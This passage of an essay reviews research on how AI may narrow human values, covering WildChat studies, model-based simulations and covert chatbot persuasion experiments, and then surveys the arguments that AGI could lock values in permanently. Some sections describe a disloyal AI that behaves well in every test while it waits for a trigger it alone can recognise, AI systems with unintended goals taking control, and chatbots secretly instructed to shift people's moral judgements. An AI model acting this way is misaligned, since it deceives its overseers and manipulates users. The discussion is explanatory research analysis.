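Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with opinions in place of numbers. They had a language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people and an "authority" whom those people consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They included whether population decline would be good for future generations and whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. In each round, the authority read the simulated people's opinions and stated a view, and they updated theirs.

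On all four topics, the agents converged on one end of the range of opinion. In the Ginsburg discussion, they started in two camps, with an overall average near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, nearly all of them were around 0.9.

The instructions probably contributed to this. They described the authority as an expert, told the agents to take an unambiguous stance, and forbade them to call the issue complex. Each agent had to state its belief in under ten words, which made a moderate position hard to express. The same language model also played every part, so any bias in the model could have moved all the agents in the same direction. The simulation shows that a group of agents can converge in this way, but it doesn't show how readily people would.

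For evidence about people, the team used WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. They used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation, about 5.4 million in total, and arranged these in a tree with narrow topics inside broader ones. Their main measure of diversity is the size of the smallest branch that contains two concepts picked at random. If that branch usually covers most of the tree, people are writing about very different things. The team focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, which they called value-laden.

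The diversity of value-laden concepts fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. When the researchers included every concept, diversity fell in both groups.

They also looked at what happened when the site switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on the date of a switch suggests the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend in value-laden diversity bent downwards at all three switches they could study.

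To check whether a change in the site's users explained this, the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for language, conversation length and other factors. Diversity was lower after version changes on all six measures, but the drop was statistically significant on only two, which did not include the main measure (p = 0.07).

Even a clear drop at each switch wouldn't show that the loop caused it. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, such as what it does well and what it refuses to discuss, and any of these could change what people ask it. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary. The measure also tracks subjects instead of opinions. Two people who ask about abortion from opposite sides both add "abortion" to the list, so a population could discuss fewer subjects while disagreeing about them as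 much as ever.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) followed individual users through WildChat and a second set of conversations, dividing each person's history into quarters. People changed how they used chatbots comparatively little, and the changes followed different patterns in the two datasets. The large trends in the population came mainly from new users arriving. The study looked at habits of use and may have missed changes in values, but its results make a trend across all WildChat users weak evidence that the chatbot changed any particular person.

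These conversations are also from 2023 and 2024. People now use far more capable systems, often with a memory of earlier conversations, so the loop could be stronger or weaker today.

### Assistants that hold people to their past values

A chatbot that remembers its user creates a different loop because it can learn from that individual. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), all at Google DeepMind, modelled a population in which everyone has such a personal assistant.

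In their model, a person's values are a point in space. A second point, the environment, stands for the values that would serve her best in current conditions, and it moves as society changes. At each step, she learns from experience and moves 5% of the remaining distance towards the environment. The assistant keeps an estimate of her values and updates it by moving it 10% of the way towards her current values. This estimate is always slightly out of date, so an assistant that acts on it pulls her back towards her past values. The strength of this pull, α, is the fraction of the distance to the estimate that she moves at each step.

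If the environment moves at a constant speed, the person ends up following it at a fixed distance. Leaving out social influence, her lag in steps is

(α + λ) / (λ × w_learn),

where λ is the assistant's learning rate (0.1) and w_learn is hers (0.05). The table gives this lag for three values of α. The last column covers a different case, in which the environment jumps once and then stays still. It shows how long the same equations imply she would take to close half the gap, if she and her assistant both started from her old values.

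| Assistant's pull (α) | Steady lag | Time to close half the gap after a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 steps | 14 steps |
| 0.1 (the default) | 40 steps | 25 steps |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 80 steps |

If each step were a month, the person with the strongest pull would hold values suited to the conditions of ten years earlier. A faster-learning assistant would shorten this lag. At α = 0.5, raising its learning rate from 0.1 to 0.5 brings the lag back down to 40 steps.

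The person may not notice that she has fallen behind. In the model, people stop using an assistant when its picture of them becomes inaccurate. But a stronger pull doesn't widen the steady gap between the person and the assistant's picture of her, because both fall behind together. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

They also call the overall effect value lock-in, but "delay" better describes what their basic equations show. They prove that the effect of any one-off disturbance eventually dies away, however strong the assistant's pull. In one of their simulations, the environment jumps at step 30 and a population with α = 0.5 appears stuck until the run ends at step 150. At the default settings, the equations imply that a person would have closed about 63% of the gap by then. After 1,000 steps, only about 0.04% of the gap would remain, and in the long run the person's original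 values make no difference.

Two of the extensions do allow a lasting effect. In the first, the assistant also moves towards a fixed set of values that its developer has chosen. Suppose it gives these the same weight as the user's own values, with the other settings at their defaults. In a stable environment, the user then settles exactly halfway between the values that suit her conditions and the developer's values, wherever she started. She stays there for as long as the developer keeps its choice, which could be a long time if someone deliberately used more advanced AI to enforce it.

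The second extension drops the assumption that the environment is independent of what people think, so society's norms move towards what people value while people move towards the norms. If no outside force acts on the norms, the equations imply that everyone settles on a weighted average of where people, their assistants' pictures of them and the norms began. Each starting point counts for a third if the assistant's pull equals its learning rate and the norms respond to people as quickly as people respond to them. The starting points would have a permanent effect even without AI, but assistants give the past more weight.

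A moral realist could take the environment in the basic model to represent the moral truth and conclude that assistants only slow its discovery. But if people partly create moral norms together, the second extension fits better, and nothing in it would bring a society back to a correct answer after an unlucky start.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model treats keeping up with change as good. If society were abandoning human rights, an assistant that held people to their old values would be protecting something valuable. They also leave out births and deaths, so the model can't be used to study whether a delay would carry over from one generation to the next.

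### Conventions among language models

AI systems increasingly communicate with one another as well as with people. If the systems develop shared habits, users who never meet could all come under the same influence.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether language models form conventions without anyone telling them to agree as a group. They used groups of 24 copies of the same model. In each round, two copies each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each copy remembered only its last five rounds, and the researchers didn't tell it that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter after about 15 rounds per member. Groups of 200 also settled on a single letter.

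Which letter won depended on more than chance. When the researchers offered one of the models only Q and M, a copy with no experience chose M 50.8% of the time, which was not statistically significantly different from an even split. By its third round, it chose M 56.3% of the time, because copies reacted differently to the same history of successes and failures when the letters were swapped. Groups of this model then favoured M. Testing each copy separately, before it had any memories, would not have revealed this tendency.

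This kind of bias makes the outcome less path-dependent. When the researchers offered the full alphabet, groups always converged on A whatever happened in the first few rounds, so the choice of model had already settled the result. If a few companies supplied most of the world's AI systems, accidents in training could matter more than accidents in how the systems later interacted.

The same bias affected how easily a convention changed. Ashery and colleagues added copies that always used the rival letter. Damon Centola and colleagues had done the same kind of test with human groups, where about a quarter of the members was enough to change the convention. Among the language models, the necessary share ranged from 2% (one copy in a group of 48) to 67%. One model abandoned its less favoured letter even without such copies.

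As in Centola's experiment, only agreement was at stake, whereas more is at stake in a dispute about whether to create happy lives. The models are also several generations old. The experiment shows that groups of AI systems can acquire a shared leaning that none of them displays alone, but not how strongly they would converge on a moral view.

### How chatbots affect people's moral views

The loop also requires AI to change people, and there is good evidence that it can do so on questions of fact. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, with effects lasting at least two months. The change presumably made people's beliefs more accurate, so a lasting influence isn't necessarily a sign that something has gone wrong.

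Researchers have begun to run similar tests on moral judgements. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. Each person then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. The chatbot argued for leniency if the person had rated an act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5.

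Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating in the leniency cases fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and to 6.8 at the follow-up. In the strictness cases, which involved only 26 people, it rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of cases that people discussed with a neutral chatbot didn't change significantly. People found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests they didn't notice the attempt to persuade them.

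The design leaves some doubt about the size of the effect. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way when people are asked again, even if nobody argues with them. The neutral cases had average ratings close to the middle, so they would show much less of this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as an explanation, but a study that also pushed ratings away from the middle would be more convincing. Two weeks is also much too short to show whether anyone's values changed permanently.

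Ordinary chatbots not instructed to persuade may have a briefer effect. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people had short conversations with one of three commercial chatbots while advising on dilemmas. All three chatbots led people to give higher priority to personal success and openness to change, relative to tradition and concern for others. The shift was gone by the next task.

That experiment also found no sign that everyone's advice was becoming alike. People reused their chatbot's words and ideas, but the chatbot had been answering their own questions, so their advice came to resemble their own conversations rather than other people's advice. A population can therefore move in one direction on average while its members continue to differ. The effect also faded, which is encouraging, although someone who consults a chatbot every day might never go long enough without it for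 the effect to wear off.

AI might even broaden a person's thinking. *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (2026), a pilot study with 29 participants, compared people who had to use AI on ethical problems with people who could choose whether to use it and people who couldn't use it. Those who had to use it considered a significantly wider range of perspectives. They also considered a somewhat larger number of different counterarguments, but with only nine or ten people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

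A chatbot can broaden each person's thinking while reducing the variety between people. Suppose three donors would each think of two considerations on their own, with no overlap, for a total of six. If a chatbot gives all three the same list of four, each donor considers twice as many, but the group considers only four. The pilot measured only how broadly each person thought.

Research on writing provides some evidence on the second. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trials in which help from a language model made people's writing more alike and influenced the views they expressed. They may not have held those views, since a person in a hurry might accept a sentence she only half agrees with. But this hardly matters for the feedback loop, because the next model would learn from the sentence she published either way.

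These experiments test only half of the feedback loop, how AI affects people. To test the whole loop, a company would have to train some versions of a chatbot on its users' recent conversations and others on older text, then assign users to them at random. It would have to repeat this over several generations of the chatbot while asking people directly about their values. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to run such randomised studies because they have the users and the data. Outside researchers could run a smaller version by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that alters the chatbot's replies.

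## The argument that advanced AI could make values permanent

Today's chatbots might entrench some values by accident, but people could use far more capable systems to entrench values deliberately and for much longer. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would let people build an institution that, with enough power behind it, could pursue their chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

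### What the argument claims

The argument assumes that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. Given that, Finnveden and colleagues make three claims:

1. People could store detailed values far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, they could build institutions out of AGI systems that competently pursued those values until something outside stopped them, or until the values themselves required them to stop.
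3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years.

These claims are about whether lock-in is feasible, not whether it is desirable or likely. Finnveden and colleagues think that locking in bad values could be a catastrophe, and they discuss only briefly how likely lock-in is. They also allow that suitable systems might take many years to develop after the first AGI.

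They are most confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve this by halting economic growth and technological progress. With nothing new happening, the society would have few reasons to change its values. Lasting trillions of years would require leaving Earth and surviving future changes in the universe, which is only about 13 billion years old. Leaving aside the chance of meeting aliens, they think a society that stable is more likely than not to be possible, and they consider a probability of at least 20% fairly safe.

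### Why past regimes changed

Half of national constitutions last no more than about 19 years, which seems to count against the idea that advanced AI could make values permanent. Finnveden and colleagues reply that we should ask whether the causes that ended past regimes would still operate. Their argument has four steps: store the values exactly, have AGI pursue them, check for drift against the stored originals, and put a dominant institution in charge. Each step should remove some of those causes.

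| Cause of change | Example | What is meant to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | A dominant institution leaves no foreign power strong enough to intervene |
| Ageing and death | After Stalin and Mao died, their successors changed course | Storage keeps the founders' values intact, and the AI systems that pursue them don't age |
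| New technology and social change | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | Checks against the originals catch any change in the AI systems' goals, and no rival is strong enough to exploit an invention |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or stand aside | Loyal AI systems replace soldiers and officials, and a dominant institution can watch everyone else |

Removing one cause of change may achieve little if the others remain. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both can be true, because most dictators could lose power in other ways before old age even if succession matters a great deal for the regimes that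 survive.

Foreign countries can influence a regime without invading it. Caplan thinks Soviet officials lost faith in their system partly because people in other countries were visibly richer and happier. A regime could remove this influence only if no other country were visibly better off.

### Storing values exactly

A written charter leaves out most of what its author thought. Nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have said about a moral problem that a new technology creates, because they didn't record enough of their views. The donor's trustees would have the same trouble with a clause about safeguarding "the future of humanity".

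Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a mind instead. One way is whole-brain emulation, a working digital copy of a person's brain that later generations could question about anything. If that proves impossible, an AGI could interview the founders at length about difficult cases and learn to predict their answers.

Computers can correct errors in stored data by comparing copies of it. Suppose each copy of each bit (a 0 or a 1) has a 1% chance of flipping in a year, far worse than ordinary hardware. Once a year, the computer restores every bit to the value that most of its copies show. With three copies, the chance that a given bit goes wrong in a year falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,400. With 31 copies, a file of a trillion bits would have about a 1 in 380 chance of containing any error after a billion years. Engineers have more efficient methods than plain copying, and similar methods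 protect calculations too.

The calculations assume that errors affect each copy independently. But a fire could destroy every copy in a building, so the institution would spread its copies across continents and eventually across planets. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. Finnveden and colleagues regard this part of the argument as solid, which seems right.

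But error correction preserves only the values the donor already had. She had no view on whether extra happy lives are good, so her digital copy wouldn't have one either. If her values are under-defined, two copies could reach opposite conclusions after reading the same two books in a different order. Finnveden and colleagues propose waking several copies, briefing them in different ways, letting some advise on how to brief the others, and having them all discuss the answer. This would reduce the influence of any single briefing, but the institution would still need a rule for handling disagreement among the copies. The rule she chose when founding the institution could then settle the question for as long as it lasts.

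### Getting AI to pursue the values

MacAskill describes how a single leading power might make its values permanent. It would write a constitution, train an AGI to understand and enforce it, and build police and military robots that obey it. It would also keep copies of the original AGI for later systems to consult. He compares this to settling disputes about the American Constitution by summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court. Two rival countries could use the same method to bind themselves to a treaty, if each could verify what the other's robots would obey.

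All of this requires solving the alignment problem, which means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In 2022, Finnveden and colleagues wrote that nobody had solved it and that there were many arguments that it could be very hard. They still thought that AI could eventually be more faithful than human staff. Most people want status, sex and survival as well as to do their work, whereas a developer who understood how AI systems acquire goals might build one that cared only about its task. Developers could also test the system in thousands of simulated emergencies and inspect the computations behind its answers.

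According to this argument, lock-in needs only an easier version of alignment. The AI systems can be about as capable as people, so nobody has to control a superintelligence. They can be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban faster, less reliable systems. Their values needn't match the founders' exactly, since a ruler might prefer a machine that shares most of his aims to a long line of human heirs who each share fewer of them than the last.

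The second of these points depends on timing. A dominant institution can take a slow, careful approach to AI, but it may have to beat less careful competitors to become dominant. Finnveden and colleagues accept that people may fail to solve alignment in time. They think AI systems with goals nobody intended would then probably control the world, rather than a changing series of human governments. Those systems might have their own reasons to make their goals permanent. MacAskill also treats an AI takeover as path-dependent, because a civilisation would probably continue afterwards with different values.

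Developers might make AI reliable enough for ordinary work, with people correcting it as they go, but never reliable enough to guard a constitution for a million years. Societies could then have AGI and still be unable to make their values permanent.

### Checking for drift

An AI that starts out faithful might not stay that way, because it has to keep learning. Human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions that change with experience, and an AGI's might too. If so, the institution couldn't preserve them just by protecting a file of goals. Learning might also change the concepts that goals rely on. If an AI's purpose is to protect humanity, learning about brain emulation might change what it counts as human, even without a hardware error.

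Finnveden and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- For an important decision, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original AI and tells it only what it needs to know.
- It regularly resets systems that do routine work to a tested state.
- Where a system needs years of experience, less experienced copies supervise it and can block dangerous actions.
- For drift that is effectively random, many systems with slightly different backgrounds vote.

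Having several AI systems check one another is like storing three copies of a bit, so that two can correct an error in the third. This works well when each system goes wrong in its own way, but less well when the same argument would persuade them all. To guard against such an argument, an institution could keep its AI systems from encountering it. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophy that might change its values, or all technological progress.

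Finnveden and colleagues concede that if institutions kept thinking about philosophy, they might all end up with similar values, either because careful reasoners would find a moral truth or because they would converge for some other reason. In that case, only institutions that refused to pursue some questions could preserve their differences, so only dogmatic founders could make distinctive values last.

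Testing also has a known weakness, because a disloyal AI could behave well in every test while it waited for a signal that the testers couldn't produce. The signal could be, for example, the two prime factors of an enormous number, which can be practically impossible to find but are easy to check by multiplying. If someone eventually presented the factors, the AI could tell that this was not one of the earlier tests. Finnveden and colleagues would respond by supervising the AI closely whenever such an input appeared, and by examining its internal workings for signs of the plan.

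They conclude that an institution could, more likely than not, eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they admit that they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. This makes their estimate much less secure than the calculations about copying, and no one has yet observed an AGI working for even a year.

### Keeping everyone else from interfering

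Natural disasters would pose little threat. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or its potential. Asteroids and supervolcanoes cause global catastrophes mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills crops. AI systems with nuclear power or a few years of stored energy could keep running until the dust cleared.

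People could be harder to manage. In the most extreme peaceful version, the institution assigns one loyal AI to watch each person at all times. In 2022, eight advanced chips rented for about $10 an hour and together could probably do at least as many calculations per second as a human brain. At that price, a watcher would cost about $88,000 a year. Computing prices have historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so another decade at that rate would bring the yearly cost to between $300 and $15,000. Manufacturers would also have to make far more chips.

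Finnveden and colleagues doubt that an institution would need to go so far. It could concentrate on stopping people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for parts of space it didn't control. Ordinary dissent would no longer threaten the institution, because it wouldn't depend on dissenters for food, taxes or soldiers. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about computer security, since a successful hack might do more damage in a world with one centre of power than in a world with many.

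An institution could be impossible to overthrow and still let its citizens change its policies by voting.

### Living longer, designing successors and settling space

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill adds other mechanisms, most of which could preserve values even if nobody wrote a constitution. The first is immortality. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Advances in medicine could also let biological people live indefinitely. Either way, the people in power when this became possible might still hold it in the distant future.

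Second, people may be able to choose their successors' values. Most future minds will probably be AI systems, and someone will design their preferences. A dictator who could do this wouldn't need to spy on his subjects, because he could make subjects who sincerely approved of him. The same technology could freeze the values of a free society. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones hold different views. If moral progress works this way, parents and companies could end it merely by making sure the next generation shared their ideals.

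Third, people may learn to edit their own minds. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and a party loyalist could make his loyalty irreversible. Some edits would be self-perpetuating, such as a desire to obey a certain teacher and to keep that desire. MacAskill thinks social pressure could spread the practice beyond extremists if people expected one another to prove their commitment to respectable opinions. Many people would presumably prefer to keep exploring, but that wouldn't help if those who had fixed their views also held the power.

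Last, space may favour defenders. If a star system is much easier to hold than to conquer, its first owners could keep it indefinitely, and the original division of space would shape what followed. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was strongest when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Settlement could begin soon after AI starts to speed up technology. MacAskill estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond.

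### From ten years to forever

Nobody would need all these technologies at the start. In MacAskill's example, the leaders of a world government can keep power for 10 years, which they use to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment could therefore come well before anyone had the means to make values permanent.

If the periods kept doubling in length, the leaders would pass a million years in power during the seventeenth. But if each period carried a 5% risk of losing power, they would have only about a 42% chance of lasting that long, and they would eventually lose power. To stay in power indefinitely, they would have to keep reducing the risk. If it began at 10% and halved with each period, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing power. MacAskill's story therefore requires rulers to keep getting better at keeping power,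 which past rulers couldn't do once they became old or a better-armed neighbour appeared.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that values could become locked in gradually. A group that didn't know what it wanted could first make society safe and stable, then spend centuries reflecting. As it grew more confident, it would become less and less likely to change course, so lock-in might not happen on any particular day.

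### Competition between powers

The lack of a single dominant power may be the biggest obstacle to lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of his case that this century could be the most important in history. He had relied on informal notes by Riedel and called his discussion "pretty hand-wavy".

Karnofsky thinks technology could remove most sources of change, including death, generational turnover, natural disasters and rulers' limited ability to monitor their societies. He sees less reason to expect it to remove competition between societies. However stable a government was at home, another could attack it, or threaten to, and force it to adapt. He offers three ways in which this might end:

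- The first country to develop AI that automates research could gain centuries' worth of technology over its rivals in a few months.
- The major powers could foresee this danger and divide up the galaxy by treaty.
- Settlements in space could turn out to be easier to defend than to attack.

He says he is far from confident in this reasoning, but he thinks most of his larger case holds without it, because people this century may still shape the transition to a world run by something very unlike humans.

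The economist Robin Hanson took the objection further in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that immortality brings neither power nor stable values. Until recently, biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values change greatly. People can copy software forever, but it still tends to decay as it ages. Hanson concludes that values would become permanent only if a single power took over the world and somehow kept its own values stable. The only scenario he considers remotely capable of this is a sudden leap in which one AI quickly surpasses everyone else combined, and he has long doubted that this will happen.

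Hanson's examples are good evidence against relying on immortality alone, but weaker evidence against the full argument of Finnveden and colleagues, because no firm has been able to revive its founders to inspect its current management. He and they largely agree that lock-in needs a dominant power. Their third claim assumes one, though it could arise by agreement among many countries instead of through a sudden leap. MacAskill thinks dominance is fairly likely even without an agreement, since very rapid growth could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Hanson doubts that growth will be so abrupt, so much of this dispute is about how fast AI will improve.

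### What competition might select

If Hanson is right and competition continues, values might still settle eventually, but into a pattern that nobody chose. Hanson argued in *On Evolved Values* that selection favours descendants, biological or artificial, that value having more descendants. Karnofsky describes a similar future in which the most ambitious and aggressive beings fill the galaxy and do little except compete for resources. Such values could last a very long time without being path-dependent, because the same kind of being would win from any starting point. Neither the clinics version nor the extinction version of the donor's charter would change the outcome.

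Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be equally good at gaining resources whatever their ultimate goals. An AI that wants to run clinics in a million years has as much reason to grow now as one that values growth for its own sake. If so, competition would stop favouring some values over others, and the initial mixture of values could persist. They think the world might even stabilise by default if this were combined with very long lives, cheap and dependable alignment, and an end to major inventions.

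The reply works best for values that an AI can postpone acting on. An AI that refuses to mistreat its workers, or insists on helping people today, gives up some growth that a less scrupulous rival would keep. Competition could then slowly eliminate its values, unless a secure territory or an enforceable treaty protected it.

Central control might protect such values, but Hanson thinks it is dangerous. In his book, MacAskill favours a "long reflection", in which humanity would avoid irreversible choices while it worked out what to value, and suggests international limits on how large any one country can become. Hanson objects that any authority strong enough to enforce these could lock in its own values, and would probably do so faster than open competition would. MacAskill writes of a "lock-in paradox", in which people must make some institutions permanent to prevent something worse from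 becoming permanent. Karnofsky's most open future, in which events stay truly unpredictable, might also need deliberate measures to keep it open.

### Distance

The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so a colony on one side could wait 200,000 years for an answer from the other. No central government could supervise such a colony, and distant settlements seem likely to drift apart, as languages do.

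Finnveden and colleagues reply that a colony wouldn't need instructions if it carried the original values and had the same protection against drift. Before leaving, the expeditions could adopt a common procedure for settling differences in method when their descendants met. A civilisation that only wanted to survive the death of the Sun could avoid most of the problem by staying within a few neighbouring star systems, where messages would take a few years.

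Distance doesn't necessarily cause values to drift, but it makes drift much harder to correct. If each of a million isolated colonies has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, we should expect about one to fail. If space favours defenders, that colony would keep its own territory and the rest would carry on, but if it favours attackers, one aggressive colony could have a large effect.

Aliens are the exception to permanence that everyone accepts. Hanson expects competition from them in roughly a billion years, so for him "forever" isn't at issue. Finnveden and colleagues also think that first contact is probably billions of years away. But *AGI and Lock-in* defines value lock-in as requiring only millions of years, so a billion would easily qualify.

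### Who would want this, and when

Finnveden and colleagues offer several reasons to think that someone would try to make their values permanent. Some rulers have wanted theirs to last. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god but one and gave his monuments names meaning that they would stand forever, but the old religion gradually returned after he died. People with kinder motives might want to ban civilisation-ending weapons permanently, or guarantee that future generations can deliberate freely. Even people with no plans for the distant future might want stability for their own sake, because if AI made technology and politics move many times faster, one human lifetime could contain centuries' worth of wars and revolutions.

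Lock-in may also become more likely over long periods. If an open society had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of entering a permanently stable state, it would have a 99.3% chance of doing so within 5,000 years. Karnofsky observes that an open society has repeated chances to close and may never reopen once it does. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance never falls towards zero, and it doesn't show which values would last or whether lock-in would happen this century.

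However, Finnveden and colleagues say that almost nobody may want an institution they couldn't later change themselves. They expect disagreement between powerful groups to be a bigger obstacle than cost. They suggest AI could also help with this disagreement, if rivals jointly built systems to enforce a compromise.

Some of this could begin before AGI arrives. MacAskill thinks leaders could probably start on lock-in escape velocity today, because he expects AGI within years or decades. Finnveden and colleagues say that AI well below human level in some areas, or even the right mix of other technologies, might be enough for extreme stability. But their main argument assumes AGI, and forecasts of its arrival vary widely. In August 2025, MacAskill cited forecasts on the site Metaculus of a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed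 forecast dates of August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for the first general one. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported much later dates. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for forecasters with strong track records.

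Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute's panel had to imagine AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The main argument for lock-in also assumes AI capable and cheap enough to replace people in any task the institution depends on, so the earliest Metaculus date may be the least relevant. However, the institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

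Taking all these matters into account, MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value will shrink by about a third this century. Suppose we could score how well the whole future goes, and today's uncertainty about the score had a variance of 100, or a standard deviation of 10. On his estimate, a well-informed observer in 2100 would on average face a variance of about 67, or a standard deviation of about 8.2. The range of likely futures would be noticeably narrower, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

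He offers no calculation for this judgement, which depends on how likely AGI is this century, whether one group comes to dominate, and whether that group tries to entrench itself and succeeds. Someone who shared Hanson's doubts about a sudden leap in AI could accept every forecast of AGI's arrival and still give a much lower estimate.

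## How long early influence lasts, and whether to commit or wait

Someone may eventually make a set of values permanent, but the donor can affect which set only if her influence lasts until then. Her trustees might abandon the charter, or her ideas might catch on and then go out of fashion. Before she promotes her current views, she needs some idea of how quickly influence fades and whether societies would adopt much the same values without her.

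### The washing-out objection

According to the washing-out objection, nearly all influence fades in the long run. Later events may reverse a change, as when a new government repeals a law. Or the same change might have come anyway, in which case the reformers only made it happen sooner.

Extinction is the usual exception, but MacAskill thinks it is less of an exception than it looks, because another species or aliens might take our place. Suppose there is a 50% chance that another species on Earth would build a civilisation, and a 50% chance that aliens would settle here if none did. Our part of the cosmos would then stay empty only a quarter of the time. If the replacements were as good as us, preventing human extinction would be worth 75% less than a simple calculation suggests, which is the example figure in his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence.

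He also argues that the exception doesn't cover an AI takeover, since a civilisation would probably continue afterwards. To call the takeover a loss for the far future, we have to judge that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours. But someone who can make that judgement has no obvious reason to refuse to compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China.

### A model of fading influence

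The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, turned the objection into a model. He considers attempts to put the world into a better state that will last. He uses the term "exogenous nullifying events" for events after which it no longer matters whether the attempt succeeded. Suppose the donor persuades a country to give future generations legal rights. A coup that abolished those rights would be one such event, and so would a treaty that made every country adopt them. Either would leave the country in the same position as if she had never campaigned.

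If these events arrive at a constant rate r per year, the chance that none has happened by time t is e^(−rt). The expected value of the attempt is then

p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt,

where p is how much the attempt raises the chance of reaching the better state, and v(t) is how much better that state is, per year, at time t. If v stays constant and the future is very long, this comes to p × v / r. A rate of 1% a year gives 100 years' worth of benefit, and a rate of 0.01% gives 10,000 years' worth.

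Tarsney used the model to compare spending $1 million on a public health programme that saves about 333 lives with spending it on research to reduce the risk of human extinction, for example from engineered pandemics. He deliberately chose figures that make the research look weak. He assumed that if all of humanity worked on nothing but survival for the next thousand years, its chance of surviving that period would rise by only one percentage point. The $1 million buys 20,000 of the 10¹⁶ hours that people will work in that time, so it raises the chance by 2 in 100 trillion.

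He then calculated the benefits from the year 3022 onwards for two futures, one in which people settle other stars at a tenth of the speed of light and one in which they stay on Earth. The table gives the value of the research as a multiple of the value of the health programme.

| Yearly rate of nullifying events | If people settle space | If they stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
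| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 0.01 |

The research is the better choice if the rate is below 0.000135 a year with space settlement, or below 0.000000012 a year without it. The two thresholds differ so much because the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of the time available. For some rates, a tenfold fall makes the research 10,000 times as valuable.

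These thresholds are sensitive to the other guesses. For the Earth-bound future, Tarsney also assumed, less pessimistically, that the research lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 billion and that future life on Earth is worth 100 times as much per year as it is today. The research is then the better choice if the rate is below about 0.6% a year.

Uncertainty about the rate also strengthens the case for the research. Suppose we give space settlement only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and, if it does happen, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the rate is as low as 1 in a million. Multiplying these two chances by the 47 million in the table still makes the research at least 47 times as valuable as the health programme. But nearly all of that value comes from a one-in-a-million possibility, and even then the research has only a tiny chance of making any difference. Many people doubt that such remote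 possibilities should decide what we do. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism holds if we simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends on letting such possibilities decide.

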